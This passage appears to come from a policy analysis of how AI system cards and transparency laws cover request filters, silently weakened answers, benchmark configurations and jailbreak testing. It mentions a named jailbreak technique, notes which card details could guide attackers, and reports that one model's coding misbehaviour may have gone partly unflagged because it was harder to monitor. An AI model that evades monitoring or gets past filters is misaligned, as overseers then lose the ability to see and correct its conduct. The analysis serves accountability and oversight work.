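| Businesses in the EU that build on the model | The developer must document the model's capabilities and limitations | Whether a filter outside the model counts, and whether trade secrets excuse silence |

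Neither state law defines "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". The narrow reading is that the phrase covers only rules for users, such as a ban on making weapons, because it comes straight after "intended uses" in the list and sounds like a reference to terms of service. The broad reading also includes technical limits, since a model that gives deliberately poor answers restricts its users more effectively than a written ban. The broad reading better fits the laws' stated aim of public transparency, but the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, so a developer that relied on it would have a credible defence.

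Large developers must also summarise the steps they took under their framework. If the framework relied on silently weakening answers about biological weapons to reduce catastrophic risk, the developer would have to include this safeguard in the summary, but might not mention that users cannot see it. The requirement less clearly covers weakening answers about AI research, because helping a competitor build a model faster is not one of the events in the definition of catastrophic risk.

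The ban on misleading statements would cover an outright lie. A developer that secretly degraded some answers to flagged biology requests, but wrote that it openly sends all such requests to a weaker model, would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Neither law bans omissions as such, so if the developer simply left out the degraded answers, the attorney general would have to show that the omission made the rest of the system card misleading.

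A developer might admit that it has to report the restriction, then redact it on grounds of public safety. Normally it would have to describe the kind of information it had removed, which would reveal that a hidden restriction existed. But that duty applies only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and the developer could argue that even the description would help attackers. Anthropic's conduct weakens that argument, because it wanted users not to notice the restriction in June but still described it in the system card.

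The EU regulator, the AI Office, is the most likely to be told about silent weakening. A code signatory that uses it against a systemic risk would have to describe it in the model report. The safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems built around them, so a signatory could argue that a filter running on its servers falls outside the chapter. That would be a weak excuse for leaving the filter out, because signatories also agree to take the surrounding system into account when they assess and reduce risk. The AI Office would not have to publish the information.

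Business customers in the EU also have a good argument that they should be told when developers make a model give worse answers on some subjects. The AI Act entitles them to documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and such a restriction is a limitation in the ordinary sense. The developer could reply that the details are a trade secret. That might justify withholding how the restriction works, but it is a less convincing reason to hide that the restriction exists.

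Under these rules, Anthropic's June restriction was probably lawful in California. In the passage that Willison preserved, Anthropic disclosed that the restriction existed, what kind of work it covered and that users would not see it. SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report clearly and conspicuously, but does not require each item inside it to be equally prominent, so a passage on page 13 of 319 was probably enough, even on the broad reading. New York's act was not yet in force.

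A developer could more easily avoid disclosing a silent restriction if it added the restriction after release. The state laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. Turning on a new filter may not count as a substantial modification. A limit built in during training, such as the one on Fable 5.2's AI research skills, comes with a new model and a new report, but it looks more like a missing ability than a restriction on use.

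Customers could also rely on ordinary consumer protection law, because both state acts leave a developer's other legal duties in place. A customer who paid for a strong model and received deliberately weakened answers might claim that the developer deceived them. The claim would be stronger if no public document mentioned the restriction.

An outsider would struggle to find a hidden restriction, so enforcement might depend on an employee reporting it. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who built a hidden limit on AI research might not qualify. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws.

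## Writing and checking a system card's account of restrictions

State disclosure laws require little detail about request filters, so a card's usefulness on this subject depends mostly on what the developer volunteers. The table lists eleven items that a card's writer or reader can check, and applies them to Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as corrected up to 25 June.

| Item | Why readers need it | Fable 5 card |
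|---|---|---|
| Categories restricted | Users can't plan around a restriction they have never heard of | Stated, p. 13 |
| Examples of blocked and allowed tasks | A label such as "cybersecurity" doesn't show where the line is | Partly stated, pp. 13 and 58 |
| Method | A trained refusal, a filter and a weakened answer fail in different ways | Stated for cybersecurity, pp. 57–58; partly stated for the rest, p. 13 |
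| What the user sees | Without a notice, users blame the model's ability | Stated, p. 14 |
| Share of traffic affected | It shows the size of the restriction and any later growth | Absent from the section on new safeguards |
| False positives | The share of traffic mixes correct and mistaken blocks | Partly stated, pp. 71–72 |
| Attack tests, with attempts and time | "No jailbreak found" means little if nobody tried hard | Stated for cybersecurity, pp. 65–69; no section for the other new filters |
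| Configuration behind each score | The same weights can give very different results | Mostly stated, pp. 13, 58 and 70 |
| Who has exemptions | Professionals need to know whether to apply | Partly stated, pp. 12, 18 and 58 |
| Known gaps | Customers and defenders need to know what not to rely on | Stated, pp. 18 and 65–69 |
| Dated record of changes | Filters change without a new model | Stated for June only, p. 2 |

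In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic names several blocked tasks, such as designing AI chips, but hardly any allowed ones. It published its detailed list of cyber tasks only in July, in a separate post. A programmer deciding in June whether to use Fable 5 for code review could not have told from the card how often the filter would interrupt.

The gap is larger for the attack tests, because only the cybersecurity chapter has a section on attacking the new filters. Anthropic's conclusion that the safeguards are extremely difficult to break therefore applies to only one of the four filters.

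The changelog is useful but stops early. An entry from 25 June corrects the alignment risk level in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", so the most widely read pages had the wrong level for sixteen days. The changelog doesn't record that Anthropic replaced the cyber filter in July and the biology filter in August. Anthropic does warn that it updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models, and that the Fable 5 results in the chapter on harmful requests are a snapshot from early June. The card would serve readers better if it linked to a page for each filter, with a version number and a date.

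### Which configuration produced the score

Anthropic ran the card's cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and published no cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic explained that testing without safeguards shows the underlying model's full ability, which matters most for judging risk, and matches what vetted cyber users get. It added that flagged cyber work goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own card.

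The first reason is sound, but the second depends on Fable 5 having a single configuration, and people use it in several. ExploitBench shows the difference between configurations well because it gives credit for partial progress. A model can capture up to 16 flags for each browser flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

| Configuration | Who meets it | Average flags captured, out of 16 |
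|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, safeguards off | Vetted cyber partners | 10.75 |
| Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Testers comparing models | 5.56 |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, with fallback | The public | Not published |
| Fable 5 through the API, without fallback | Developers who keep the default | Not published |
| Fable 5 after a successful jailbreak | Attackers | Not published, but possibly close to Mythos 5 |

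Subscribers won't necessarily get Mythos 5's results, though a hurried reader might assume they will because the cover names both models and the two share weights. A subscriber whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 gets a model that succeeded about a tenth as often as Mythos 5 in the Firefox test.

Fable 5's cyber skill is worth reporting because it is still in the weights, and an attacker who gets past the filter can use it.

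The third is that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are interchangeable for cyber work. Through the API, a flagged task stops unless the developer has set up fallback, so Fable 5 might score well below Opus 4.8. The published ExploitBench score for Opus 4.8 also comes from runs with its safeguards off, while the public version presumably keeps its default cyber filters.

Fable 5 could also do better than Opus 4.8 in one respect, since it may capture some flags before the filter fires. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the average number of flags it captures before the filter fires.

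System prompts change results too. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests through the API without a system prompt, but 0.49% with the claude.ai prompt. With the same prompt, its rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.94% to 98.51%. A developer that advertised 0.01% and 98.51% together would be combining results from two different setups.

Even a developer can mislabel its own figures. On 11 June, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card. Every score should come with the model's name, the state of its filters, the fallback rule, the system prompt and the date.

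GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that the released version blocks exploit creation and is limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review. Before launch, OpenAI said it would give access for advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and later to users of its Daybreak Blue programme. Most customers will therefore never have access to the ability that the score measures.

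### What the newest cards contain

The section numbers in Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that Anthropic has kept the same chapter order since June, which makes its cards easier to compare. Google's fullest document is its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google has since made a second model in the family generally available, as *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November.

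The comparison also includes xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and, for open weights, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a downloadable safety classifier. In the table, "heading" means that a card has a section on the subject, however fully the developer covers it. A dash means that headings and published accounts don't settle the item.

| Item | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.20 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
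|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Heading, sections 2.2 and 3 | Heading for distillation | Heading, pp. 56–57 | Partly stated, sections 2 and 4 | Not applicable |
| Method | – | Heading for real-time safeguards | Heading, p. 9 | – | Stated |
| False positives | – | – | – | – | Partly stated, in the results |
| Attack tests | – | Heading for jailbreak resistance | Heading, pp. 58–61 | Partly stated, section 2 | – |
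| Configuration | Partly stated | – | – | Partly stated, section 1 | Stated, by model size |
| Exemptions | Partly stated, in the launch post | – | Heading, p. 11 | – | Not applicable |
| Known gaps | – | – | – | Partly stated, section 2 | Stated, section 2.1 |
| Record of changes | – | Heading for a changelog | Partly stated, in Google's card index | – | – |

None of the newest cards has headings that show whether it covers the other three items: examples of blocked and allowed tasks, what the user sees, and the share of traffic affected. Ordinary customers need these items most. Google's chapters on safeguards have no heading for any of them, or for wrongly blocked requests.

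Google's reporting has still improved a great deal. In April 2025, it published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The Argon report has eight pages on misuse safeguards alone. They separate tests of what the safeguards cover from tests of whether they withstand attack, and explain how Google rates the severity of jailbreaks. Another section describes a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

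Google's cards for its smaller models give much less detail. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on limitations and acceptable use. The company also writes that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", which nobody could check. A checkable version, with invented numbers, would be: "On 3 August we replaced the cyber filter. On 400 new attacks, the miss rate fell from 6% to 2%, and the share of coding requests wrongly blocked rose from 0.1% to 0.2%."

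Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives the date the company published or last updated each card. The Argon card is dated 13 October. Readers can tell from a date that a card may have changed, but not what changed.

xAI's clearest list of categories is in an older card, which names twelve kinds of serious crime that the refusal tests for Grok 4 Fast cover, including ransomware attacks and "unlawfully hacking into computer systems" (xAI, 2025). A penetration tester, who uses the same techniques with the client's permission, can't tell from this list whether the model would refuse their requests.

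The open-weight classifier shows how the checklist changes when the developer doesn't run the model. It judges text against a written policy that the operator supplies, so the operator has to report the categories, the notices and the exemptions. OpenAI gives the larger version an F1 score of 82.9% on one moderation test. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful items flagged:

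*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A classifier with 82.9% precision and 82.9% recall gets this score, as does one with 75% precision and 92.7% recall. The second would raise many more false alarms, so a card should give both precision and recall. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that this one can be slow and expensive to run.

OpenAI also handled a gap well in its account of GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It then describes its monitoring of outside use and immediately admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra may therefore have drawn fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misbehaviour. Readers might not make that connection if the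 admission came a hundred pages later.

Mowshowitz's review suggests a twelfth item, the result that would have changed the decision. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the higher biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have crossed it. Without that number, readers can see a score rise from card to card but can't tell how close it is to triggering new restrictions.

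### A fuller report on one filter

In November, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known material, and classifiers help them find images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI published a model card with the classifier, which is rare in this field. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) assesses the card. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal for model cards, co-wrote the paper, so the group was likely to welcome the format.

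OpenAI describes the classifier's design and intended use, defines its categories, and outlines the training and test data, some of which came from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also shows how precision and recall trade off, which helps a platform choose its own setting. A platform that sends every flag to a human reviewer can accept more false alarms than one that deletes images automatically.

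The most valuable part is the breakdown by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images of people tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

An overall figure could have hidden this. If a tenth of a test set were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would catch about 85% overall, and nobody would have reason to look further.

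Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for exposing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They can't tell whether other classifiers do better, because the other developers publish no cards. They name fear of criticism or legal liability as a major obstacle to openness. Voluntary disclosure makes this worse, because the only company that publishes its failures gets bad press that a competitor with a worse filter avoids. Requiring all developers to disclose their failures would remove that disadvantage.

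System cards also need to break down results for request filters by language and professional field. For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic tested benign requests in seven languages but combined the languages in its main results. A model could refuse far more requests in Hindi than in English, and readers couldn't tell from the average.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 includes another measure worth copying, in which OpenAI reports what share of forbidden images each of two filters catches. One filter checks the prompt and the other checks the finished image. OpenAI also reports how many forbidden images the prompt filter catches that the image filter misses.

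Suppose the image filter catches 90 of 100 forbidden images and the prompt filter catches 60. If the filters' mistakes were independent, only about four images would get past both. But if 59 of the 60 are among the 90, the prompt filter adds only one, and nine get through. Developers who rely on several layers of protection should publish the number of images that get past all of them, because it shows whether the layers miss the same images. However, an automated grader decides which images count as forbidden, so the figure leaves out any forbidden images the grader misses.

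### What attackers can learn from a card

Attackers read system cards too, and some details would help them choose where to start. An attacker could infer from the 27-turn average in the Fable 5 card that short sessions are safer than long ones. Anthropic also named a published technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that Trajectory Labs used with some success to get single answers.

Leaving details of a filter out of the system card gives only limited protection, because anyone with an account can probe a visible filter, and a well-funded attacker will do so whatever the card contains. The omission makes attacks harder for less skilled people, but it also keeps the information from customers and outside researchers, who have less reason to spend weeks probing.

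Anthropic published its list of cyber tasks in July, and its automated attacker had about as little success against Fable 5.1 in September as against Fable 5 in June. This is only weak evidence that publishing the list did no damage, because the filter changed between the two tests and Anthropic has not said whether the attacker used the list.

The risk varies a great deal between items:

| Treatment | Items | Reason |
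|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Categories, what the user sees, share of traffic, false positives, exemption rules, configurations, dates of changes | Attackers can learn most of this by using the product, and the rest gives them little help |
| Publish with care | Examples near the boundary, method, catch rates for each layer, attack results | Readers need the finding but not the wording that worked |
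| Give only to auditors or regulators | Attack prompts used in training, jailbreaks that still work, signals that link suspicious accounts | Attackers could use these directly |

Verifying applicants' documents protects against fraud better than withholding the exemption rules, even though published rules could show a fraudster which documents to forge. Honest applicants would struggle to apply without the rules, and Anthropic already publishes detailed entry requirements for its cyber programme.

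Developers can keep a classifier's exact cut-off private with little harm to anyone. Customers need to know how often the filter misses requests or wrongly blocks them, and knowing that it acts at 0.6 rather than 0.8 is of little use to them. Unfixed jailbreaks should become public eventually, as software flaws do, and developers can state in the card how many remain unfixed and when they expect to describe them.

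The breakdown by race in OpenAI's image classifier card is a harder case, because an offender could use it to learn which material is more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues answer that hiding a risk doesn't remove it. Platforms that know about the gap can lower their cut-off or add human review, and organisations that supply training data can help to close it. Those benefits seem to outweigh what an offender could gain from one percentage, but that judgement would change if the card identified particular features that make an image undetectable.

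### Length and placement

Experts easily found Anthropic's admission that one restriction would be invisible. It was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, and a reader of the forum Hacker News quoted it 52 minutes after someone posted a link to the card.

The main problem was the two-page executive summary. Even in the corrected version, it describes the biology and cybersecurity safeguards but doesn't mention the filters for distillation and frontier AI development. A manager who read only the summary would have missed half of the new restrictions.

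Even Mowshowitz, who reviews most system cards, wrote that he had to pass over various things because this one was 319 pages long. The facts about the cyber filter alone are scattered, with the categories and user notices on pages 13 and 14, the method on pages 57 and 58, the detection rate on page 59 and the attack tests on pages 65 to 69.

A one-page table of restrictions straight after the summary would fix most of this. Each row could give the category, the notice the user sees, the error rates and the page with the details. Google did something similar for Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post published on 13 October, introduced the company's approach, and the long report was available for specialists.

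Outside raters have so far paid more attention to how much developers publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models had 122 pages, about two of them on external evaluations. It also noted the level of detail and whether results came with human and AI baselines. The Fable 5 card is more than two and a half times as long, but a page count would not reveal that its section on new safeguards omits the share of traffic. The institute's comparison dates from July 2025, before any of the cards in the tables above. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index is current, but it scores how models behave rather than what developers disclose.

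Traceability is a better test of a system card's account of restrictions than length. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, traces a chain from a test result and a safety claim to a safeguard and the risk that remains. For Fable 5's cyber filter, readers can't trace the remaining risk, because Anthropic did not report what the model achieves before the filter raises a flag.

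Readers can also check a card against the product. They can first compare the categories in the card, the launch announcement and the developer guide, since the announcement for Fable 5 left one out. They can then send a few of the developer's own examples of allowed and blocked tasks through both the app and the API, and record which model answers and what notice appears. Anyone who relies on the card should save a dated copy, because the developer can rewrite it.
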